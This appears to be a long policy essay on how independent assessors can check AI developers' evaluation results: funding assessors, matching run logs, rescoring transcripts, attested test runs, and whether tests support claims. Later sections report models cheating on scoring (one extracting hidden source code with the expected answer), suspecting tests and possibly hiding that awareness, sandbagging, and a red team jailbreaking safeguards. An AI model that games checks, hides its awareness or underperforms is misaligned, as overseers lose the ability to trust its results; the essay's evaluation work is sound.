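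There is a decent case for using private firms as assessors. Governments are slow to hire people who can test frontier models, while private firms can pay for them and would compete to find better methods. Officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and technical experts would judge whether a model meets that level. Freedman hopes that this separation would "insulate the facts" from politics.

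Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks the market would reward lenient assessors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade bundles of loans. If an agency hesitated to give the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Government certification did not make the agencies strict, because the penalties came about a decade later and never threatened their survival, while a strict agency would have lost its customers immediately.

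Some research supports Scholl's account of the incentives. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Customers may put less pressure on verifiers to be strict in AI than in building safety. A person buying a building wants a strict fire inspector, but Scholl suspects that some buyers of AI would see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer cares about features, since much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. The protection from lawsuits weakens that pressure further, because it makes a certificate valuable to the developer even if no customer reads it.

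Supporters of licensing could reply that Scholl objects to developers choosing their verifiers, which a licensing scheme does not have to allow. The government could license the firms and assign them at random. Scholl anticipates this and answers that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive better testing. In Gujarat, auditors did not compete for plants but earned more for accurate readings. A licensing body could replace that competition with a similar incentive by repeating a sample of each verifier's tests and giving more work to those whose results held up.

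Repeat tests would also reduce the delay, because they can expose a careless verifier within months, whereas a regulator that waits for a catastrophe before revoking a licence will act too late. The weakness is again that there is no reliable result to compare with. If the verifier and the licensing body both fail to elicit a dangerous ability, the verifier earns a bonus for being wrong. On balance, Scholl's argument is strong against a market in which developers pick the verifier, but considerably weaker against licensing itself. California's SB 813 has working groups write standards for verifiers, and it would help if those standards also covered how verifiers are assigned to developers.

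### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each large developer would contribute a fixed share of its spending on AI development, for example 0.05 percent of capital expenditure. For companies that invest between $19 billion and $100 billion, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, in the same range as a large company's audit fees. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate after a set period.

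This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat system, and it takes both selection and payment away from the individual developer. But it leaves the industry as a whole in a strong position. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, would convene the first donors. If contributions are voluntary, the largest donor can threaten to stop contributing. A levy set by law would remove that threat.

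Brundage and colleagues list further ways to pay assessors, including through insurers, a regulator's fund, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They give particular attention to insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Payment by insurers works best for ordinary losses, because a policy has a limit and the insurer has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times that limit or a thousand. Philanthropy already pays for much of the work and frees assessors from relying on fees, but they still need the developer's permission for access.

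The paper does not recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on which works apart from a few studies, such as the one in Gujarat. It urges progress by the end of 2026, before the industry grows used to developers paying their own assessors. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire their own auditors by the same deadline.

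## Checking that reported results are complete and accurate

Once the assessor can see the developer's records, they can check whether the developer left out results that would change the conclusion and whether the published results contain mistakes. The quality of the test is a separate question, since a complete and accurate score can still have little bearing on the claim.

Financial auditors have to test both completeness and accuracy before they rely on a company's own lists. For AI test results, the work goes in this order:

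1. Obtain a list of every test run from a source the evaluation team does not control.
2. Match the list to computing or system logs.
3. Compare the test plan with what the developer reported.
4. Rescore a sample of transcripts, the full records of what the model did.
5. Repeat a sample of the tests.
6. Explain every difference.

Repeating a test, as in step 5, is a poor way to find out that someone picked the best of several results, so going straight to that step would be a mistake, even for an assessor who is short of time.

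### Why completeness comes first

Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks at least 98 percent of harmful requests, but the filter really misses 5 percent. In a single test with 100 requests, the chance of seeing two or fewer misses is about 12 percent, so the test will usually contradict the claim. If the developer runs five such tests and publishes only the best, the chance rises to about 47 percent:

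*1 − (1 − 0.118)⁵ ≈ 0.47*

Suppose a system has a true miss rate of 5 percent, and its vendor runs five tests of 100 requests each but publishes only the best result. The chance that at least one test shows a miss rate of 2 percent or lower is about 47 percent. With twenty tests it is 92 percent. The vendor does not have to falsify anything, so an assessor who rescored all 100 published transcripts would find no errors. Repeating the test would not help much either, because the assessor would typically see five misses in 100 new requests instead of two, and chance could easily explain a gap that small. Access to all five original tests would give the assessor 500 requests, probably with about 25 misses. The chance that the combined results would show a miss rate of 2 percent or lower is less than one in a thousand.

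This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the developer sends the same 100 requests every time and the filter always misses the same five, rerunning the test gives the same result. The developer could still get a better result by trying several sets of requests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote on answers from two anonymous models. The leaderboard let some developers test private variants and withhold the scores of those they did not release. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, so the gap was probably due to chance, but a developer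 who published only the higher score would have outranked those four models without improving its own.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their paper gives two different figures for the simulated advantage, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. The experiment with identical copies does not depend on the simulation. It is a useful warning for assessors because selective reporting was possible even though outside users cast all the votes.

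### Finding every run

Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company withheld negative findings. To find out, the assessor needs a list of runs from a source other than the evaluation team, such as the scheduler that assigns jobs to chips, billing records, or the gateway through which requests reach the model. Someone outside the evaluation team should export the list, or the assessor should have direct access to it.

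The assessor then checks each published run against the logs to confirm it, and checks each logged run against the published results to find any that the developer did not report. Auditors match invoices and shipments in both directions in the same way.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks for the same two-way match when a company claims to log everything its AI agent does. A log can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, so a second record must come from a different source and cover every route. If engineers can also run tests through a colleague's account on another cluster, the gateway's records will miss those tests.

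Logs can be incomplete even when nobody means to hide anything. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that SWE-agent, a widely used harness for software tasks, left some tool calls out of its saved records in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. An assessor can catch this by comparing the number of calls in the harness's log with the number recorded at the gateway.

Most unmatched runs will probably have innocent explanations, but the assessor and the developer should agree on valid reasons for excluding a run before the assessor looks at the scores. Unfinished runs need particular attention because an engineer may have cancelled a test when the early results looked bad, before it produced a final score.

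Zhao's rules for reaching a verdict work well here. If a developer claims to have reported every run, one authenticated run that it left out contradicts the claim, even if half the other logs are missing. The assessor needs records of every run to support the claim. If some are missing and no omitted run has been found, the assessor leaves the claim undecided and names the missing records.

### Comparing the plan with the report

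A test plan is most useful if it is dated before the first run. It should state the tasks, the number of attempts, the budget, the model version, the scoring rule and which result will be the headline. The assessor compares each item with the published report and asks about anything that changed or is missing. Such plans have no settled format. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

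Changing the plan can be legitimate, since an evaluator has to try different prompts to find out the most a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, accepts this in *Best Practice* (2026), its guidance for outside evaluators, but asks them to document what they changed in each round, why, and how it affected the results. With that record, an assessor can tell whether the evaluator was drawing out the model's abilities or just picking the best results. Choosing the highest score from many set-ups is cautious if the claim is that a model *cannot* do something, but flattering if the claim is that the model is the best on the market.

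Software can help enforce a plan. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes a log that records every request before and after the harness sends it. A run that stops partway can resume only if the log matches the beginning of the frozen plan, so nobody can quietly skip an awkward item.

Without a plan, outsiders can see that a number changed but can't easily tell whether the change was a correction. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-6 Astra model. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2 percent in the early copies, 2 percent when the post became widely visible, and 4.2 percent again the next day. OpenAI's reported score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a mathematics test went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. OpenAI said most evaluations have a few percentage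 points of noise, and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models.

An outsider can check a little of this with arithmetic. The mathematics test was the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this level has 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41 private. The three percentages match 36, 32 and 34 solved problems out of 41, so four problems account for the ten-point drop. Nobody can do the same calculation for the hallucination rate because the technical report does not give the number of test items, as two Stanford researchers pointed out to Forlini.

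### Rescoring the transcripts

With a script, the assessor can recalculate the published score from all the transcripts. The PCAOB also allows auditors to examine every item instead of a sample, for example when they can automate the procedure. Recalculation catches arithmetic errors and mixed-up files but not a faulty scoring script, so people also have to read some of the transcripts and score them independently.

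The number they have to read depends on the error rate the assessor wants to rule out. If a share *p* of the scores is wrong, a random sample of *n* transcripts will contain no wrong scores with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the sample size:

*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)*

The last column comes from a similar calculation that allows for one wrong score in the sample.

| Error rate to rule out with 95 percent confidence | Transcripts needed if no score is wrong | Transcripts needed if one score is wrong |
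|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 46 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 473 |

An assessor who reads 59 transcripts and finds no wrong scores can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 5 percent. The assessor has to choose the number of transcripts in advance. Finding an error and then reading more transcripts until the numbers look acceptable biases the result, just as publishing only the best of five runs does.

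The formula also assumes that the assessor selects transcripts at random from the complete list and that errors are independent of one another, but errors in AI tests often come in groups. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at each of the forty hacking tasks, and the scoring script gets all ten attempts at one task wrong. A random sample of 59 from the 400 transcripts will miss all ten about one time in five. A careful assessor would also read one attempt from every task, which takes only 40 transcripts and is certain to include one of the ten.

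If the developer claims that its model lacks an ability, the assessor should sample mainly from the runs marked as failures, to look for successes that the script missed. If there are 380 such runs and the assessor wants to rule out an error rate of 1 percent, they might as well read them all.

Some reported failures are not caused by the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in its test of xAI's Grok 4, 8 of 48 problems had network errors or timeouts, which generally counted as wrong answers. An assessor should count such failures separately. Transcripts are also worth keeping, because they allow grading errors to be corrected without running the models again. According to the same page, Epoch found a fault in its grading of one problem in January 2026 and was able to correct the scores of five model configurations from their saved answers.

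### Repeating a sample of tests

An assessor needs a test's exact settings to repeat it, but published results rarely include them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 213 reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 95 percent were missing the temperature (the setting that controls randomness), the maximum answer length, or both. This is one more reason to get the harness and its configuration from the developer.

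Even with the right settings, the assessor may have a fault in their own set-up, so a sensible first step is to reproduce a result that nobody disputes. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It first reproduced the developer's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, to rule out errors in how it was running the model.

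Checking reported results can matter a great deal. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how Epoch AI ran the same model, GLM-4.6, through 15 hosting companies. The model scored around 80 percent on GPQA Diamond with some of them and below 40 percent with others, partly because some answers were empty or cut off.

The assessor also has to record which model answered each request. In June 2026, several organisations tried to test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the system refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 percent. A tester who missed this would have published Opus 4.8's score as Fable 5's.

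### When the two results differ

Suppose the developer reports that its filter missed 12 of 400 harmful requests, or 3 percent. The assessor tries 100 requests and the filter misses 9 of them, or 9 percent. Taken together, the filter missed 21 of 500, or 4.2 percent. The usual test divides the gap by the amount that chance would typically produce if both samples had the same true rate:

*z = (0.09 − 0.03) ÷ √(0.042 × 0.958 × (1/400 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.7*

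A value of 2.7 or more, in either direction, would come up by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The formula is an approximation that works poorly with so few failures. An exact calculation gives about 2 percent, which still makes chance a poor explanation.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the requests are independent. Suppose both samples consist of groups of five rewordings of the same request, and the correlation between outcomes within a group is 0.5. Then each sample contains only as much information as an independent sample a third of its size, and z falls to about 1.5, which is unremarkable. The assessor needs to know how both sides wrote their requests before giving the difference much weight.

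If the difference holds up, the assessor should confirm that both sides tested the same version of the filter with the same settings. The developer can then run the assessor's 100 requests through its own set-up, while the assessor runs 100 requests chosen at random from the developer's 400. If the assessor's requests have a high miss rate on both set-ups, they are harder than the developer's. If the assessor's set-up has a high miss rate on both sets of requests, the two set-ups are configured differently, and the assessor should find out how. The same reviewers should also rescore all 21 misses and a sample of the blocked requests, in case the two sides define a miss differently.

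If none of this explains the gap, the assessor can run 300 new requests and analyse them separately from the first 100, because those prompted the question. Around nine misses would match the developer's rate, while around 27 would match the assessor's. In the meantime, it would be wrong to report the combined 4.2 percent, because it may describe neither test. The PCAOB requires auditors to resolve an inconsistency like this and to consider its effect on the rest of the audit. If the developer's figure is wrong because of a careless configuration, the developer's other results from the same harness are suspect too.

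A small repeat test is much more useful for finding large differences than for confirming a match. If the assessor had seen five misses in 100, z would have been only about 1.0, even though 5 percent is two-thirds higher than 3 percent.

Comparing individual items often reveals the cause of a discrepancy faster than comparing totals. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compares official and repeated results item by item for three models on fourteen public benchmarks. On one benchmark, the software had changed the order of the rows. On another, a model's official answers were blank and scored zero, while in the repeat the model gave real answers that scored low. On a third, about 92 percent of item scores agreed, which is consistent with randomness in the model's answers. The total scores alone would not have distinguished a broken test from ordinary variation.

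### How far published and outside results have differed

In the best-known case, OpenAI said in late 2024 that its o3 model could solve over 25 percent of FrontierMath problems, but Epoch AI's test in April 2025 gave about 10 percent (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). BusinessGhana reports that the 25 percent was likely an upper bound from a version with more computing power than the public one. OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch lists other possible reasons for the gap, including a stronger harness at OpenAI and different problem sets, one with 180 problems and the other with 290. OpenAI's figure could therefore have been accurate, but a customer who expected the public model to reach it would have been disappointed.

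The launch of Astra in 2026 produced an even larger gap, though the benchmark's owner, ARC Prize, disclosed it much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that figure for a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. With the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only its own notes, Astra scored 62.7 percent.

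The higher figure also involved a smaller choice about which reasoning setting to report. A draft that OpenAI gave to journalists had 98.6 percent, which matches ARC Prize's result at the highest of six reasoning settings. The published 99.9 percent matches the result two settings lower. OpenAI discloses in its post that its scores are the maximum at any setting, and here the choice added only 1.3 points. But with the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent across the six settings.

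A developer can also choose which test results to publish. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI found that the model looked about two months behind the leading US models on the benchmarks its developer had reported, and about eight months behind on CAISI's own set. CAISI had committed to its set in advance, so it could not have picked benchmarks after seeing the results. On GPQA Diamond, the model scored 90 percent, compared with 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent, compared with 60. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China in AI, and developers may report public benchmarks simply because everyone can run them. Still, the successful GPQA check suggests that the choice of tests was a larger issue than false scores.

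Other comparisons found much closer agreement. Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond scores of eight companies' leading models with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. The comparison covers a single benchmark and could have missed gaps of up to about 4 to 6 points. Developers reported seven of the published scores. Six of those were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher, which could be due to mild selection or chance.

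*dQwen3.5* (2026), which introduces a new family of language models, compares 18 published scores of other companies' models with the developers' own reruns. The median difference was about two points, but two programming results differed by about 13 points because the original evaluation scripts generated or processed the answers differently.

These cases suggest that invented scores are rarer than scores obtained under favourable conditions, which is another reason to spend time on the list of runs and the test plan. Many results have also had no outside check. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models with publicly available weights and found third-party evaluations in only eight. In 22 reports, developers had copied some or all of the scores for competing models from elsewhere, so differences in scores may come from the test set-ups rather than the models.

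### Signed logs and attested test runs

Developers can make their records harder to alter. In a hash chain, each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An outside service can add a trusted timestamp, which proves that a file existed at a certain time. *NovaFabric* (2026) combines digital signatures, timestamps and a tamper-evident log to seal complete records of AI agents' runs.

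These methods protect an entry after the software has written it, but they cannot ensure that the entry was true to begin with. *Hearsay* describes a test in which a harness with a hash chain was made to write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. A hash chain is as consistent over false records as over true ones. The developer can also rebuild the whole chain with different contents unless someone else holds an earlier hash. An assessor should therefore collect the latest hash on the first day and at intervals afterwards.

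Measurements can be unreliable even when the log is perfect. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* describes two studies that used language models as measuring instruments. The records had no defects, but in both studies the measurements failed a threshold the researchers set in advance.

An attested test run goes further, because special hardware vouches for what happened. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype using a secure enclave. It works roughly as follows:

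1. The enclave starts from a known software image, and the hardware signs a statement identifying that image.
2. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result, with a signed statement that ties it to hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
4. A customer can later check that an answer came from a model with the same hash.

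Hardware attestation would prevent the developer from altering the score or secretly deploying a different model to customers who make the check. Both problems otherwise take a lot of work to solve. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) tested similar protections in a small experiment, where the verification step rejected reused signed statements and substituted results.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran only a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model ran in a compressed form, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 percent. An attested result for a compressed model may therefore understate the abilities of the full model.

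Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, almost 50 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor outside the enclave.) The prototype ran at 1.84 tokens a second. At that speed, one machine would need about 69 years for the 4 billion tokens that the forty hacking tasks could use. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about five times, but these chips also had limits, and the largest models need many chips at once. Cryptographic proofs that avoid special hardware are orders of magnitude slower.

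Everyone involved also has to trust the company that makes the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as good as the enclave's design and the reference list used to check its software. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several companies' hardware, so that each reader can choose which to trust. But a flaw in any one company's hardware could expose the model and the questions.

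Attestation does not stop a developer from making five attested runs and showing the assessor only the best one. The assessor can prevent this by issuing a number for each run before it starts and asking for the result of every number. The developer could also try different set-ups outside the enclave until one scores well, then use that one for the attested run. Those earlier trials would appear only in the computing logs.

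## Checking that a test supports the claim made from it

Suppose the assessor has confirmed that the model solved two of the forty hacking tasks and that the developer left nothing out. Before accepting the developer's claim that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, the assessor also has to know whether the tasks resemble a serious attack and whether the model could have done better with more help.

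### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI recommends a different set-up for each of the three main kinds of claim. The last column below gives a typical mismatch.

| Claim | Set-up it needs | Set-up that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do at its strongest | The best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | A basic harness with a small budget |
| How well a safeguard holds | The safeguards customers will get, and the strongest attack the expected attackers could afford | A list of harmful questions, asked plainly |
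| How two models compare | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with the harness chosen beforehand | A tuned harness for one model and a basic one for the other |

If the developer ran the forty tasks with its safety filter on, the score is poor evidence for either of the first two claims. The filter may have hidden some of the model's ability, and nobody tried to get past it.

Tests of safeguards need a determined attacker. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop an attack that produced forbidden hacking help on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They built a custom harness that reused the same trick from one message to the next. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI also reports that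 the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity hacking attack from its outside red-teaming campaigns. That is good evidence that the safeguards block attacks people had already found, but a new team might find another just as quickly.

The test can also be too harsh. If the claim is about ordinary criminals, an attack that needs a team of specialists and a huge computing budget would make the safeguard look weaker against such criminals than it is.

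An easy test can hide a real difference between two models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59 percent. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. When the test's makers, SecureBio, required the models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35.

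### What can distort a score

Even a suitable set-up can give a misleading score. An assessor can check for six common causes.

| Cause | Usual effect on the score | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Successes plotted against tokens used, and the reason each run stopped |
| Exploited scoring | Too high | Transcripts of the successful runs, and a list of those disqualified |
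| Awareness of being tested | Too low for abilities, too good for behaviour | Reasoning traces, and results from the same tasks with the signs of a test removed |
| Refusals | Too low for abilities | The number of refusals, and the score with and without them |
| Contamination (the model has seen the answers) | Too high | Dates when the tasks became public, search logs, results on new tasks |
| Broken tasks | Usually too low | A reference solution for each task that passes the scorer |

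For a claim that a model lacks an ability, the causes that lower the score matter most.

### Weak elicitation

Larger budgets have also improved results outside AISI's simulated network attack, where the gain was up to 59 percent. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a hacking task can be, measured by the time a skilled human would need, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. For the leading models, that length was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

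Longer tasks take more tokens, so a small token budget cuts off the hardest ones first, and those matter most to a claim about serious attacks. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

A larger token budget does not always improve results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. The gains below are averages across the models.

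| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

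The two software benchmarks already had generous budgets, which partly explains their small gains. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. An assessor therefore can't assume that a particular budget is too small, but can check whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

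*growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2*

Growth here means the gain in score that a tenfold increase in budget would bring if the trend continued. Growth of less than 1 percentage point is treated as weak. Suppose the hacking model solved its first task early and its second after 9 million of its 10 million tokens. Its score would be 2.5 percent at half the limit and 5 percent at the limit, so growth would be about 8.3 points. One extra success is very little data, but it is enough reason to run the test for longer.

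A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The model may have hit a limit on its number of actions, lost track of its earlier work because the harness managed its memory badly, or lacked feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the harness told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. A hacker usually finds out whether a login worked, so a hacking test should give the model that information. On tasks where a real user would get no such feedback, providing it could make the model look more capable than it is.

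If the score never levels off, there is no well-defined maximum to report, as METR (2026) points out. The developer can still report the highest score as a lower bound. METR also describes comparing models by how much each has to spend to reach a fixed target score. Comparing models at one small budget tends to hide progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. In AISI's hacking tests, the trend for leading models over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

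Cost is a weak reason to use a small token budget on a small test. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of forty tasks would cost about $4,000. The total grows quickly for larger sets of tasks, and each further gain in success rate costs more than the last, because AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate.

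A result also applies only to the version tested. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one solved a simulated attack that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, but a claim based on the older one would have been out of date.

### Exploited scoring

METR's time-horizon estimate is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with 50% success. Shortcuts had inflated the estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 6 hours to about 13. The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR (2026) reports that in one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

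METR's standard method counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Cheating inflates a score, but correcting for it can push the score too low, because a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. If there is no time for that, the developer should publish the score with and without the correction, so that readers can see how much difference it makes.

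Because the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was unusable, METR judged the model partly by other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and by the long-term trend in AI abilities. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors. This is a reasonable use of a developer's results, but METR's conclusion therefore rested partly on OpenAI's own figures.

Newer models seem to cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security startup Gray Swan, whose benchmark covers 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, while models from several other companies had rates above 10 percent. These rates depend heavily on the tasks, so they may not carry over to another test. But even at a rate of 0.8 percent, a model would cheat in about three of 400 hacking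 runs, which could matter a lot if it succeeded only a few times. With so few successes, an assessor can read the transcript of each one.

### Awareness of being tested

In Apollo's sandbagging test, GPT-5.5 scored well, but in 52 percent of the samples it seemed to suspect it was being tested. The good scores still prove that the model could answer the questions, but they leave uncertain whether it would behave as well when the situation did not look like a test.

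Suspicion was less common across Apollo's wider set of tests, but it increased with each newer model. Apollo found it in 11.7 percent of samples from a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex, 17.3 percent from a pre-release version of GPT-5.4, and 22.1 percent from GPT-5.5.

A fall in these numbers would not necessarily be an improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol voiced less suspicion, and Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the model could be less aware of the test or its awareness could be "less visible to evaluators." Forkast concludes that the model has learned not to voice its awareness. Forkast's evidence is that the model reasons about grading more often than its predecessor did, which is consistent with that conclusion but does not establish it.

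Evaluators disagree about how much models' awareness of their situation undermines evaluations. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue long-term goals. Both could be right, because a model can change its behaviour in a test without having a long-term goal.

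### Refusals, contamination and broken tasks

Refusals can make a very capable model look harmless. On one of SecureBio's tests of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score cannot exceed 10 percent. SecureBio therefore also gives a corrected score based only on the questions a model answers. Opus 4's corrected score was higher than that of GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7 percent and refused almost nothing. The corrected score can overstate a model's ability, however, if the few questions it answers are easier than the rest.

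It is also not always obvious what counts as a refusal. On one biosecurity task, GPT-5.5 partly or fully refused in 23 percent of runs but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. In another set of tasks, it sometimes declined and then offered a "safer" alternative that satisfied much of the original request. A script that gives zero to any reply containing "I can't help with that" would not count this help, so people should read a sample of the refusals.

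Contamination is mainly a danger for comparisons and claims of high ability. If a model fails a test despite having seen the answers, the case that it lacks the ability is stronger. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or new tasks and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of a public set of tasks but 50 percent of a new set that people find equally hard. The gap is a strong hint of contamination, although the new tasks may also differ in ways nobody noticed.

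A task may be broken because a file is missing, the instructions are ambiguous, or the scorer demands a detail that nobody mentioned. If 30 of the 40 hacking tasks were impossible, the model's two successes would be 20 percent of the possible tasks, not 5 percent of all 40. Other mistakes can raise the score, such as leaving the answer in a folder the model can open. Even experienced evaluators publish tests with such faults. METR removed flawed tasks when it updated its suite for 2026, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*.

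Better models make some of these problems worse, because they find more shortcuts and the tasks that people can easily check become too easy for them. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Why alarming results need less support

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, as when GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 20-hour network attack in only one of ten attempts. A developer can't prove that a model is incapable of something, because no finite set of tests can rule out every better harness, larger budget and cleverer prompt that someone might try later. The most the tests can show is that a serious effort failed.

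Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a certain ability. A weakly elicited test detects the ability in half of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 2 percent of those that lack it. A success would then raise the probability that the model has the ability from 50 to about 96 percent, while a failure would lower it only to about 34 percent.

| Test | Chance that the model has the ability after a success | Chance after a failure |
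|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation (finds the ability 50 percent of the time) | 96 percent | 34 percent |
| Strong elicitation (finds it 95 percent of the time) | 98 percent | 5 percent |

Success on either test is convincing evidence that the model has the ability. After a failure on the weak test, there is still about a one in three chance that the model has it, so the value of a reassuring result depends almost entirely on how well the testers elicited the ability.

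Developers also usually have little reason to invent an alarming result, because it can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. An assessor can often accept such a result after reading the transcripts to confirm that the model did not cheat and that the scorer worked. For a reassuring result, the assessor also needs to check the budget, the refusals and the tasks, and look for signs of sandbagging.

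Alarming results can also serve a company's interests. A company may want to advertise how powerful its model is, and an alarming result about a competitor's model deserves as much scrutiny as a reassuring one about its own. Even a real success shows only that the model can do the task under the conditions tested. AISI noted that its simulated network had no active defences and that the model started with access to it, so GPT-5.5's success may not carry over to a well-defended company.

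A single successful attack disproves the claim that nobody can get past a safeguard, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker failed. When a test compares two models, an error in either direction can't be excused as cautious, because it makes one model look better and the other look worse by comparison.

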